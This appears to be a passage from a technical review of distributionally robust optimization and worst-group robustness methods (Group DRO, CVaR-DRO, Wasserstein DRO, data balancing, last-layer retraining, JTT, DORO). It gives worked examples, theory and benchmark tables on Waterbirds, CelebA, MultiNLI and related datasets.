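| Loss | ERM | CVaR, α = 40% | KL, δ = 0.24 | χ², δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 9.8% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| 6 | 20% | 50% | 21.8% | 24.9% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 48.5% | 37.2% |
| Weighted loss | 4.4 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

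A radius such as 0.25 is hard to interpret until we translate it into shares of the population. A subpopulation that makes up a share α of the data is at KL distance log(1/α) and χ² distance 1/α − 1 from the whole. For a 5% group, these distances are 3.0 and 19. A radius of 0.5 is therefore too small to include a test population made up entirely of that group, but it allows the group's share to rise from 5% to about 38% under KL and about 20% under χ².

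For a χ² ball, the worst-case loss is at most the average loss plus √δ times the standard deviation of the loss. This bound is exact when δ is small enough that no example's weight reaches zero. Training on a small χ² ball is therefore close to ERM with a penalty on the standard deviation of the loss. Some statisticians shrink δ in proportion to 1/n as the number of examples n grows, because they are guarding against sampling error. A developer who expects the population itself to change has to keep δ fixed.

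Like CVaR, KL and χ² balls protect against shifts in the proportions of the kinds of examples already in the data.

### Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball can contain new inputs. The developer chooses a cost c(z,z′) for changing an example z into z′, such as the distance between two images in pixel values. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the lowest average cost of turning the examples of P into those of Q, and the ball of radius ρ contains every Q within that distance. Under mild conditions on the loss and the cost, the dual is

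$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(\ell(\theta;z')-\lambda\,c(z,z')\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

Here λ is the penalty per unit of change. For a given λ, the worst-case change to each training example can be found separately. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, approximate these changes with a few gradient steps that raise the loss, while keeping each input within a distance ρ of the original. Adversarial training works this way. This limit on each input is stricter than the full Wasserstein ball, which allows a few examples to move a long way while the others stay unchanged.

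For simple models the inner search disappears altogether. For a linear model with coefficients β, squared loss and changes to the inputs only, Hanselle and colleagues show that a small radius adds approximately

$$2\rho\,\|\beta\|_*\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i|y_i-\hat y_i|$$

to the ERM objective, where ŷ is the prediction and ‖·‖\* is the norm dual to the one in the cost. The effect is a penalty on large coefficients that gets stronger when the model fits badly. Blanchet and colleagues list ridge regression and the LASSO, two standard penalized regressions, among the older estimators that are exactly DRO for a suitable ambiguity set.

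The radius is the average amount of change allowed, as measured by a cost function, so the choice of cost function determines the type of shift covered. A cost based on pixel distance suits sensor noise or mild blur. It describes the change from photographs to sketches poorly, because a photograph and a sketch of the same dog are far apart in pixels. The developer can also assign a cost to changing labels, and a very high cost keeps them fixed.

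### The Group DRO algorithm

Group DRO in its usual form has no radius. It also needs no dual, because the inner maximum is over only m numbers, the average losses R_g of the m groups. A softer version is τ log Σ p_g exp(R_g/τ), where p_g is the share of group g in the data. This is the KL formula at a fixed temperature, applied to groups instead of examples, and it tends to Group DRO as τ goes to zero.

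Training on a group-level dual is awkward in practice. A batch gives only a noisy estimate of each group's average loss, and taking the maximum of a noisy number and zero gives a result that is too high on average. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this by keeping a weight q_g for each group and updating the weights and the model in turn. After choosing initial parameters and weights, for example q_g = 1/m, the algorithm repeats four steps:

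1. Draw a group g at random, each with the same probability, and draw an example (x,y) from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ(θ;x,y)), where η_q is a step size. Leave the other weights alone.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Move the parameters against the gradient of the example's loss, scaled by the group's new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ(θ;x,y).

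Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, η_q = 0.1, η_θ = 0.01, and the model has a single parameter, θ = 1. The algorithm draws an example from the small group, with a loss of 2 and a gradient of 3. The small group's weight becomes 0.5 × e^(0.1 × 2) = 0.611, so the weights sum to 1.111. Dividing by this sum gives weights of 0.450 for the large group and 0.550 for the small one. The parameter then becomes 1 − 0.01 × 0.550 × 3 = 0.9835.

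If the next example comes from the large group and has a loss of 0.1, that group's weight rises only from 0.450 to 0.453. A group gains weight over time only if its losses stay higher than those of the other groups. An earlier algorithm switched at every step to the group with the worst average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version adds less than 5% to ordinary training time.

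They also prove that it converges if the loss is convex in the parameters, non-negative and bounded by B_ℓ, the gradients are bounded by B_∇, and the parameters stay within a distance B_Θ of zero. Average the parameters over T steps, and compare their worst-group loss with the best achievable one. The expected gap is at most

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}$$

If all three constants are 1, the bound after a million steps is 0.04 for four groups. For 64 groups, as in the finer division of CelebA, it is 0.92, which is of little use because it is nearly the whole range of the loss. The algorithm has no such guarantee for the neural networks used on the image benchmarks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters.

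Group weights often settle down during training, and in some cases good weights fixed in advance could replace the algorithm. Sagawa and colleagues show that if the loss, the parameter space and the ambiguity set are convex, and the latter two are also compact, the ambiguity set contains a distribution Q\* such that the DRO solution also minimizes the average loss under Q\*. But finding Q\* requires solving the DRO problem first. Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. In their counterexample, with two data points and one parameter, the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

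### The guarantee for subpopulations

CVaR-DRO bounds the loss on subpopulations without requiring anyone to specify them. If a model's CVaR at level α is v, its expected loss is at most v on every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, because the ambiguity set contains each such subpopulation. A KL ball of radius log(1/α) or a χ² ball of radius 1/α − 1 also contains them, so its worst-case loss is an upper bound too. John Duchi, Hongseok Namkoong and their co-authors developed much of the theory behind this use of DRO, which they describe as learning models with uniform performance.

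The guarantee applies only if the test population makes up at least a fraction α of the training population. Like Group DRO's guarantee, it therefore usually does not cover a new hospital.

It also concerns the CVaR of the population, whereas training minimizes the CVaR of a sample. Duchi and Namkoong (2021) bounded the difference, and Zhou and Liu extended the analysis. Their result requires independent examples from one distribution, bounded data, losses between 0 and some maximum M, and a class of models that is not too complex. With n examples, the excess worst-case loss (the gap to the best model in the class) then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2k\*)), where k\* = k/(k − 1). For χ² this is n^(−1/4), so a developer needs 16 times as many examples to halve the gap. As k grows, the rate approaches the n^(−1/2) rate for ordinary averages, at which four times as many examples halve the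 gap. This is partly because, at a fixed radius, the ambiguity set shrinks as k grows.

Zhou and Liu's main objection to Duchi and Namkoong's earlier bound applies even to very simple models. The bound depends on how many functions it takes to approximate every loss function in the class closely at every point. This number is infinite for classifiers that label one interval of the number line as positive, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, because any two different intervals disagree at some point, where their losses differ by 1. Zhou and Liu start instead from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random signs. But their explicit bounds for linear classifiers, kernel methods and small networks still rely on the same kind of count, and the bound for networks with one hidden layer grows with the number of hidden units. Such bounds are too loose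 to be informative for the large networks used on the benchmarks.

The guarantee is also weak when the value v is large. Models A and B from the first section err on 40% and 10% of the small group. If we count errors as the loss, the CVaR at the 5% level is 78% for A and 100% for B. Both are valid upper bounds on the small group's error, but B's is far above the actual 10%. B's bound is so loose because it must cover every 5% of the data, including a subset made up entirely of B's mistakes.

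### When divergence-based DRO agrees with ERM

These figures also show that CVaR ranks A above B, as ERM does, while Group DRO ranks B above A. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved more generally that DRO over a divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as ERM when the loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

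The proof uses the fact that the 0-1 loss takes only two values. The worst-case reweighting raises the weight of all errors equally and lowers the weight of all correct answers equally, so the worst-case error depends only on the average error e, and it rises with e until it reaches 100%. It is e/α for CVaR and e + √(δe(1 − e)) for a χ² ball, both capped at 100%. All classifiers that reach the cap tie. For CVaR at the 5% level, these include B and every other model whose average error is 5% or more.

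| Worst-case error | Model A | Model B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average error) | 3.9% | 5.25% | A |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 78% | 100% | A |
| χ² ball on examples, δ = 0.5 | 17.6% | 21.0% | A |
| χ² ball on groups, δ = 0.5 | 9.8% | 6.0% | B |
| Group DRO | 40% | 10% | B |

Choosing hyperparameters by worst-case 0-1 error over a divergence ball therefore gives the same result as choosing them by average accuracy, except when candidates tie at 100% worst-case error.

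In practice, however, developers train on a surrogate such as cross-entropy, because the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient. Unlike the 0-1 loss, the surrogate also depends on the model's confidence. Hu and colleagues have two results for this case. The first assumes that the model can represent any function, that the true training distribution is known, and that the surrogate is a commonly used one. Under these assumptions, DRO has a solution that predicts the most likely label for every input under the training distribution, just as ERM does. Those predictions remain the best ones after a pure X-shift, but DRO gives no added protection against a Y|X-shift.

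Their second result covers finite data and limited models, including neural networks, when the output is a single number. The opponent's weight on an example depends only on its loss, and higher losses get higher weights. Multiplying each gradient by such a weight has the same effect as using a steeper loss function, one that punishes large errors more. Any stationary point of DRO training is therefore also a stationary point of ERM with some steeper loss. Such a loss is more sensitive to outliers, and in classification it still aims at the best classifier for the training distribution. (In regression, where the developer often cares about the same loss in training and testing, the extra steepness can provide real robustness.)

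The two methods can produce different classifiers when the model is limited, because a steeper loss can lead to a different solution, sometimes a better one for a rare group. Suppose that A's errors are confident and have a cross-entropy loss of 3 each, that B's errors are hesitant and have a loss of 1 each, and that correct answers have almost no loss. The CVaR at the 5% level is then 3.9 × 3/5 = 2.3 for A and 1 for B, so CVaR-DRO selects B. This choice depends on the model's confidence, not on who belongs to the small group.

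Hu and colleagues' remedy is to take away the opponent's freedom to weight each example separately. The developer sorts the data into categories that may become more or less common, and the opponent can change only the weights of whole categories, within a divergence ball. For a χ² ball that is not too large, the worst-case loss becomes

$$R+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g(R_g-R)^2}$$

where R is the average loss. The second term measures how unequal the groups are. It is large for A and small for B, and this is why the fourth row of the table favours B. Group DRO uses the same restriction with no limit on the change in proportions.

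They tested this on eight datasets with linear models and a KL ball of radius 0.5. They made twelve comparisons, eight with groups defined by class and four with groups defined by subcategory. DRO over groups had the lowest worst-case error in eleven of them, while DRO over single examples improved on ERM in only two. On Adult, a census dataset, the worst-case error over class proportions was 30.4% for both ERM and DRO over examples, and 19.1% for DRO over groups. Average error was higher for DRO over groups, at 18.7% compared with 15.3% for ERM. These experiments measured exactly the shift that the groups described, so they confirm the theory but don't show what happens when the developer picks the wrong groups.

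### When reweighting ends at the ERM solution

A model that fits all its training data is optimal for both ERM and Group DRO, so group structure does not help. But a large network can fit the data in many ways, some of which may be more robust than others, and DRO could still help if it led training to one of these. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai et al., 2022) gives conditions under which it does not. The paper studies methods that can change the weights of training examples during training, a class that includes fixed weighting, CVaR-DRO and Group DRO.

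The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a linear model with squared loss. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. The example weights change how much of each input is added but cannot introduce a new direction. If the parameters start at zero, they remain a combination of the training inputs, and only one such combination fits all the labels.

Suppose a model with three parameters is trained on two examples, the input (1, 0, 1) with label 1 and the input (0, 1, 1) with label −1. The parameters (1, −1, 0) fit both labels, as do (2, 0, −1) and infinitely many others, but of these only (1, −1, 0) is a combination of the two inputs. Gradient descent from zero therefore ends at (1, −1, 0) whether the developer weights the examples equally or gives one of them 90% of the weight.

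The argument assumes that the steps are small, that there is no penalty on the parameters, and that every example's weight converges to a value above zero. Zhai and colleagues extend it to very wide neural networks, whose parameters move so little in training that the network behaves almost like a linear model. They show that once the weights are close to their limits, the training error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, so the parameters move only a limited distance from then on and the linear approximation stays accurate. The smallest weight affects how fast the error shrinks, but not where training ends. For classification with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, so the comparable result is about their direction. Under both ERM and reweighting, it converges to the direction of the classifier with the widest margin between the classes.

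Group DRO can satisfy the assumption about the weights. It updates a group's weight by multiplying it by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the loss, so once the losses shrink by a constant factor at each step, the changes in the weights become negligible. CVaR-DRO fits the assumption less well, because it gives zero weight to examples whose loss is below a cutoff, and these examples keep changing.

The assumption about wide networks is the most doubtful for the image benchmarks, because developers usually start from a pretrained network of ordinary width, whose internal features can change during training. Sagawa and colleagues' results with standard settings agree with the theory on CelebA, where ERM and Group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, however, Group DRO was clearly ahead even though both methods fitted all the training data. The theorem therefore explains why reweighting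 can fail, but not that it must do so on every network in use.

The usual reply is regularization, a penalty or early stopping that keeps the model from fitting every training example. A penalty of μ times the squared size of the parameters has the following effect on the two examples above.

| Penalty μ | Weights on the two examples | Prediction for label 1 | Prediction for label −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
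| 0.001 | 50% and 50% | 0.998 | −0.998 |
| 0.001 | 10% and 90% | 0.990 | −0.999 |
| 1 | 50% and 50% | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 10% and 90% | −0.13 | −0.60 |

The weights make almost no difference with the small penalty, but with the large one the model can no longer fit both labels. It has to give up accuracy on one example to gain it on the other, and the weights determine which. The weights therefore matter only when the regularization is strong enough to raise the training loss noticeably, and Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on neural networks support this.

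Regularization does not solve the first problem, because Hu and colleagues' result on the 0-1 loss holds for any two classifiers, however they were trained. A developer who wants DRO to favour a rare group in a large network therefore needs to both restrict the opponent's weights and regularize enough to keep the training losses from becoming equal.

### Variants in current use

Group labels are one way to restrict the opponent, and limiting the type of shift is another. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python library with 14 DRO formulations, two of which restrict CVaR to one type of shift. Marginal CVaR lets the opponent reweight inputs but not the labels for a given input (an X-shift). Conditional CVaR lets it reweight the labels for a given input (a Y|X-shift).

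Marginal CVaR can avoid the agreement with ERM when labels are noisy. Suppose that in the example with two models, every input has the error rate of its group. The opponent can then no longer pick out only the mistakes, and the worst 5% of inputs is the small group. The marginal CVaR is 40% for A and 10% for B, the same as under Group DRO but without group labels. If the input determines the label, as it nearly does for photographs of birds, the model is either right or wrong on each input. The opponent can then pick out the mistakes again, unless the developer also requires similar inputs to have similar weights.

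The other formulations in the library show how far the field has moved beyond the basic sets. Besides CVaR, KL, χ² and Wasserstein DRO, they include:

- total variation, a third way to measure how uneven the weights are
- maximum mean discrepancy, which compares distributions through a kernel (a measure of similarity between examples)
- Sinkhorn DRO, which adds an entropy term to the Wasserstein distance
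- an outlier-robust Wasserstein version, for training data that may contain corrupted records
- hybrids that let the opponent both move and reweight examples.

Researchers have also modified CVaR-DRO to deal with outliers. DORO, for example, ignores a small fraction of the highest losses. The library's 14 formulations do not include Group DRO, even though researchers run it on the image benchmarks more often than any other DRO method.

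The formulations combine with nine kinds of model to give 79 methods out of 126 possible pairs. For linear and kernel models, the library solves the optimization problem exactly or nearly exactly. For tree ensembles and neural networks, it offers only approximate methods, and only for the classical Wasserstein and divergence-based sets. Computing time used to be a serious obstacle even for small problems. On 10,000 examples, Liu and colleagues' faster implementation cut the time for marginal CVaR from more than two hours with a direct implementation to 2.7 seconds, and for KL-DRO from 32 seconds to 2.3.

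In 2026, Hanselle and colleagues compared Wasserstein and KL-based DRO on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 19 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog. They trained an image network on clean photographs and chose the hyperparameters using three kinds of validation data.

| Validation data | ERM error | KL error | Wasserstein error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 25.1% | 26.0% | 19.5% |
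| Other groups of corruptions | 25.1% | 25.3% | 16.7% |
| The group of corruptions in the test | 25.1% | 24.4% | 14.2% |

One would expect this pattern from the ambiguity sets. KL DRO only reweights the clean training photographs, so it cannot prepare the model for blurred ones, whereas Wasserstein DRO changes the pixels themselves. They found a similar difference for a model that predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. They trained it on requests for help and tested it on conversations about harmful topics, and its error was 49.0% with ERM, 49.2% with KL DRO and 40.1% with Wasserstein DRO. Adding random noise to the inputs gave a slightly lower error still, 38.8%.

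Knowing the type of shift therefore helps greatly in choosing a method, and validation data from the training distribution may not reveal it. When Hanselle and colleagues chose both the method and its hyperparameters by error on clean images, the error on corrupted images was 24.4%, barely better than ERM, although Wasserstein DRO would have reached 19.5%. When they used error on other groups of corruptions instead, the selected method reached 16.7%, and a combination of several robust methods reached 14.8%.

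## Experiments with known groups

Sagawa and colleagues tested whether Group DRO stops a network from relying on an attribute the developer has already identified. They fine-tuned the image network ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. Every training example had a group label.

### Why Group DRO needs regularization

Sagawa and colleagues first trained with standard settings until the networks fitted the training data. This took 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. They then tried two ways of preventing a perfect fit. The first was a stronger L2 penalty on the size of the parameters, with the coefficient raised from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping, after one epoch on the two image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The table gives test accuracy.

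| Training | Dataset | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
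| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group, so Group DRO had no poorly fitted group to improve. The networks fail on new examples from the rare groups because they memorize the training examples without learning anything that generalizes. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO brings no improvement with these settings, although it was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds.

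With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's training accuracy on its worst group fell to 35.7%, while group DRO's was 97.5%. ERM did poorly because the 56 waterbirds on land barely affect the average loss. The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images. On MultiNLI, BERT did not benefit from a stronger penalty, and early stopping alone produced the gain.

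Regularization made ERM worse on the rare groups of both image datasets. Comparing ERM and Group DRO at the same penalty therefore exaggerates the benefit of Group DRO, since a developer would choose the best settings for each method. Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods at their best settings, choosing the penalty and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They included a simpler method that samples training examples from every group equally often.

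| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Compared with ERM, Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

These Group DRO scores include a correction for group size. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to the loss of each group g, where n_g is its number of training examples and C is a tunable constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The small group then still counts as the worst after its training loss falls below the others, so the algorithm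 keeps focusing on it. With the strong penalty, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. At C = 4, the correction was too strong, and performance on the large groups got worse.

### Balancing the training data

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared Group DRO with two simpler methods that balance the data. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. Balanced sampling keeps all the data but draws from every group equally often. On the two image datasets, balanced sampling alone achieved more than 85% of Group DRO's gain over ERM. A developer without group labels can balance the classes instead.

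For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, ran each combination five times, and selected the best by worst-group validation accuracy. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
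| Class subsampling | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Class-balanced sampling | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group-balanced sampling | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group subsampling keeps only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, but it scored two points higher than Group DRO on that dataset. The difference is within the variation between runs, and the three methods that train with group labels differed significantly only on MultiNLI. Subsampling took a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for Group DRO.

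Balancing works because, once the four groups are equally large, half of each class appears on each background, so the background no longer predicts the bird. Subsampling also depends much less on regularization, because it removes examples that a large network could otherwise fit whatever their weights. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weakly regularized models, Group DRO lost 10.3 points on average and group subsampling lost 1.5.

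Balanced sampling with early stopping has a similar effect to subsampling. In one epoch on CelebA, a balanced sampler draws about 40,700 images from each of the four groups. It therefore draws each of the 1,387 images of blond men about 29 times, but uses only about 43% of the 71,629 images of women without blond hair.

MultiNLI is the exception, with Group DRO more than eight points ahead of balancing. Only 7% of its training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn much more than that shortcut to do well. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest leaves 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing this much data hurts more than removing a mild correlation helps. Group DRO can give more weight to the groups on which the model does poorly without discarding data. But Bell and colleagues found MultiNLI unsuitable for measuring how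 models handle spurious correlations. Group DRO's clearest advantage over balancing may therefore come from handling rare groups, not from removing shortcuts.

ERM also did far better than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, with a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds (up from 63.7%) and 79.7% on CelebA (up from 47.8%). Group DRO's lead over ERM shrank from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds, and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. Both teams selected models with group-labelled validation data, but Idrissi and colleagues searched over more settings, including learning rates and batch sizes. Much of the earlier gap thus seems to come from less thorough tuning of ERM.

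Every score in the table depends on group labels in the validation set. Idrissi and colleagues also selected models by average validation accuracy, which needs no such labels, and reported how far worst-group accuracy fell. Subtracting these drops from the four-dataset means gives the following.

| Training method | Validation without group labels | Validation with group labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.9% | 73.5% |
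| Group subsampling | 68.4% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 65.6% | 80.5% |

ERM with a labelled validation set did eight points better than Group DRO without one. Validation sets are also smaller than training sets, so a developer who can afford to label only some of the data should start there. (A developer who has labelled the whole training set can set part of it aside for validation, so few people would face the lower-left cell of this table in practice.)

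### Retraining the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that developers who have group-labelled validation data should also train on it. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), retrains only the last layer of the network, which classifies an image by a weighted sum of the features the earlier layers compute.

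They first checked whether those features were good enough. They trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM, then tested it on the original images and on the same birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the originals and 93.7% on grey. When the training data had no birds on the "wrong" background, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4% on the originals but was still 94.0% on grey. A network that saw only grey backgrounds in training reached 95.5%. The networks had therefore learned to recognize birds almost as well as they would have without the shortcut, but their last layers relied too heavily on the background.

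DFR corrects this in four steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Take all validation examples from the smallest group and an equal number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of these examples, with an L1 penalty that removes features of little use.

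Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the last two steps with ten random subsets and average the resulting weights. The only hyperparameter they tune is the penalty strength.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

DFR matches Group DRO except on MultiNLI, and it needs no group labels in the training set. But its final classifier is trained on validation examples that Group DRO uses only for tuning. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), the Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. The comparison therefore shows that DFR makes good use of a balanced validation set, not that it would outperform Group DRO if both were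 trained on the same data. Kirichenko and colleagues say that retraining the last layer on the original training data works significantly worse.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* compares discarding, repeating and reweighting examples as ways to balance the data. With Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the choice strongly affected worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA but hardly changed average accuracy.

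### DRO without group labels

In theory, CVaR-DRO protects even rare, unlabelled groups. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) compared it with their own method, JTT, which trains a model with ERM for a limited number of epochs and records which training examples it gets wrong. JTT then trains a new model on a dataset that repeats each of those examples several times. A briefly trained network tends to rely on the shortcut, so its mistakes should include many examples from the rare groups.

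| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR-DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

CVaR-DRO improved substantially on ERM only on CelebA, where it also cut average accuracy from 95.6% to 82.5%. CVaR-DRO and JTT both emphasize examples with high loss, but JTT selects them once, while CVaR-DRO selects them again at every step. On Waterbirds, JTT's list of mistakes had roughly 260 images, including about 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The examples that CVaR-DRO emphasized kept changing, and at some points they included only 20% of that group. To test whether this explained the difference, Liu and colleagues updated JTT's list during the second stage. Updating every 50 epochs gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6%,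 but updating every 10 epochs gave 77.1%, close to the CVaR-DRO score.

Some of JTT's benefit seems to come from balancing the classes. When Liu and colleagues removed waterbirds on water from the list of examples that JTT upweights, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, even though the background in those images matches the bird. They suggest that these images help because only 23% of the training set are waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their runs, JTT averaged 74.1% over the four datasets, barely above ERM at 73.5% and below class-balanced sampling at 76.2%. JTT is therefore a weaker competitor to Group DRO than its original results suggest.

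Both CVaR-DRO and JTT need group labels for validation. When Liu and colleagues tuned them for average accuracy, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell to 36.1% for CVaR-DRO and 40.6% for JTT. However, JTT does not need many labels. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set (119 images) and 76.0% with a twentieth.

#### Outliers and DORO

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) traced part of the trouble with CVaR-DRO to outliers such as mislabelled examples. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, CVaR-DRO and χ²-DRO scored below ERM, and their test accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples. On the remaining examples, both DRO methods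 became stable and accurate. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the instability returned, while ERM changed only slightly.

The removal step alone would be weak evidence, because it deletes hard examples along with mislabeled ones. Adding false labels is a cleaner test, since the researchers know those labels are wrong.

DORO modifies DRO by ignoring a small fraction ε of the examples with the highest losses in each batch, then applying CVaR or χ² to the rest. For the five losses 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10 from the theory section, CVaR at the 40% level is 8. With ε = 20%, DORO drops the example with loss 10, which lowers the CVaR to 4.9. Dropping that example helps if its label is wrong, but if it belongs to a rare group, DORO discards an example that DRO should protect.

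| Worst-group accuracy | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR-DRO | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| χ²-DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| χ²-DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO improved on the corresponding DRO method in all six comparisons, but some gains are small. On COMPAS its lead over ERM is less than half a point, and on CivilComments the 95% confidence intervals of ERM and both DORO versions overlap. The CelebA scores cannot be compared with those above, because Zhai and colleagues used a smaller network and 16 overlapping groups. They also used group labels to choose the final models, and found no satisfactory way to choose them without the labels.

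DORO reduced the instability but did not remove it. On CelebA, average accuracy varied between epochs with a standard deviation of 11.5 points for CVaR-DRO, 4.0 for CVaR-DORO and 0.7 for ERM. The CVaR level α was also hard to set in advance. Theory suggests setting it to the smallest group's share of the data, which was about 0.8% for Zhai and colleagues, but 10% worked best for CVaR-DRO. Liu and colleagues had found that 0.85% worked best on the same images, but with different groups and a different network.

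*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes DORO on theoretical grounds. DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, and its rule of dropping the highest losses can fail even at estimating the mean of contaminated data.

Even with perfect group labels, Group DRO is a poor choice when one group has much noisier labels than the rest. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) built a small artificial dataset with groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, and flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. Group DRO then trained only on the noisy group, because that group's loss always stayed the highest. The paper's alternative, which favours groups whose training steps also reduce the loss on the others, lowered the worst-group test loss from 0.35 to 0.25.

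### Large pretrained models

All the results so far come from models that are small and old by current standards, and some recent papers still use these models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests its method on ResNet-50 and BERT. Consistent with the 2019 results, it treats Group DRO with early stopping as the strongest version of Group DRO.

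Using a larger pretrained model does not by itself fix low worst-group accuracy. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) includes results for an ordinary linear classifier trained on features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. With the large ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, average accuracy was 97.6% on Waterbirds and 94.7% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was 65.9% and 28.3%.

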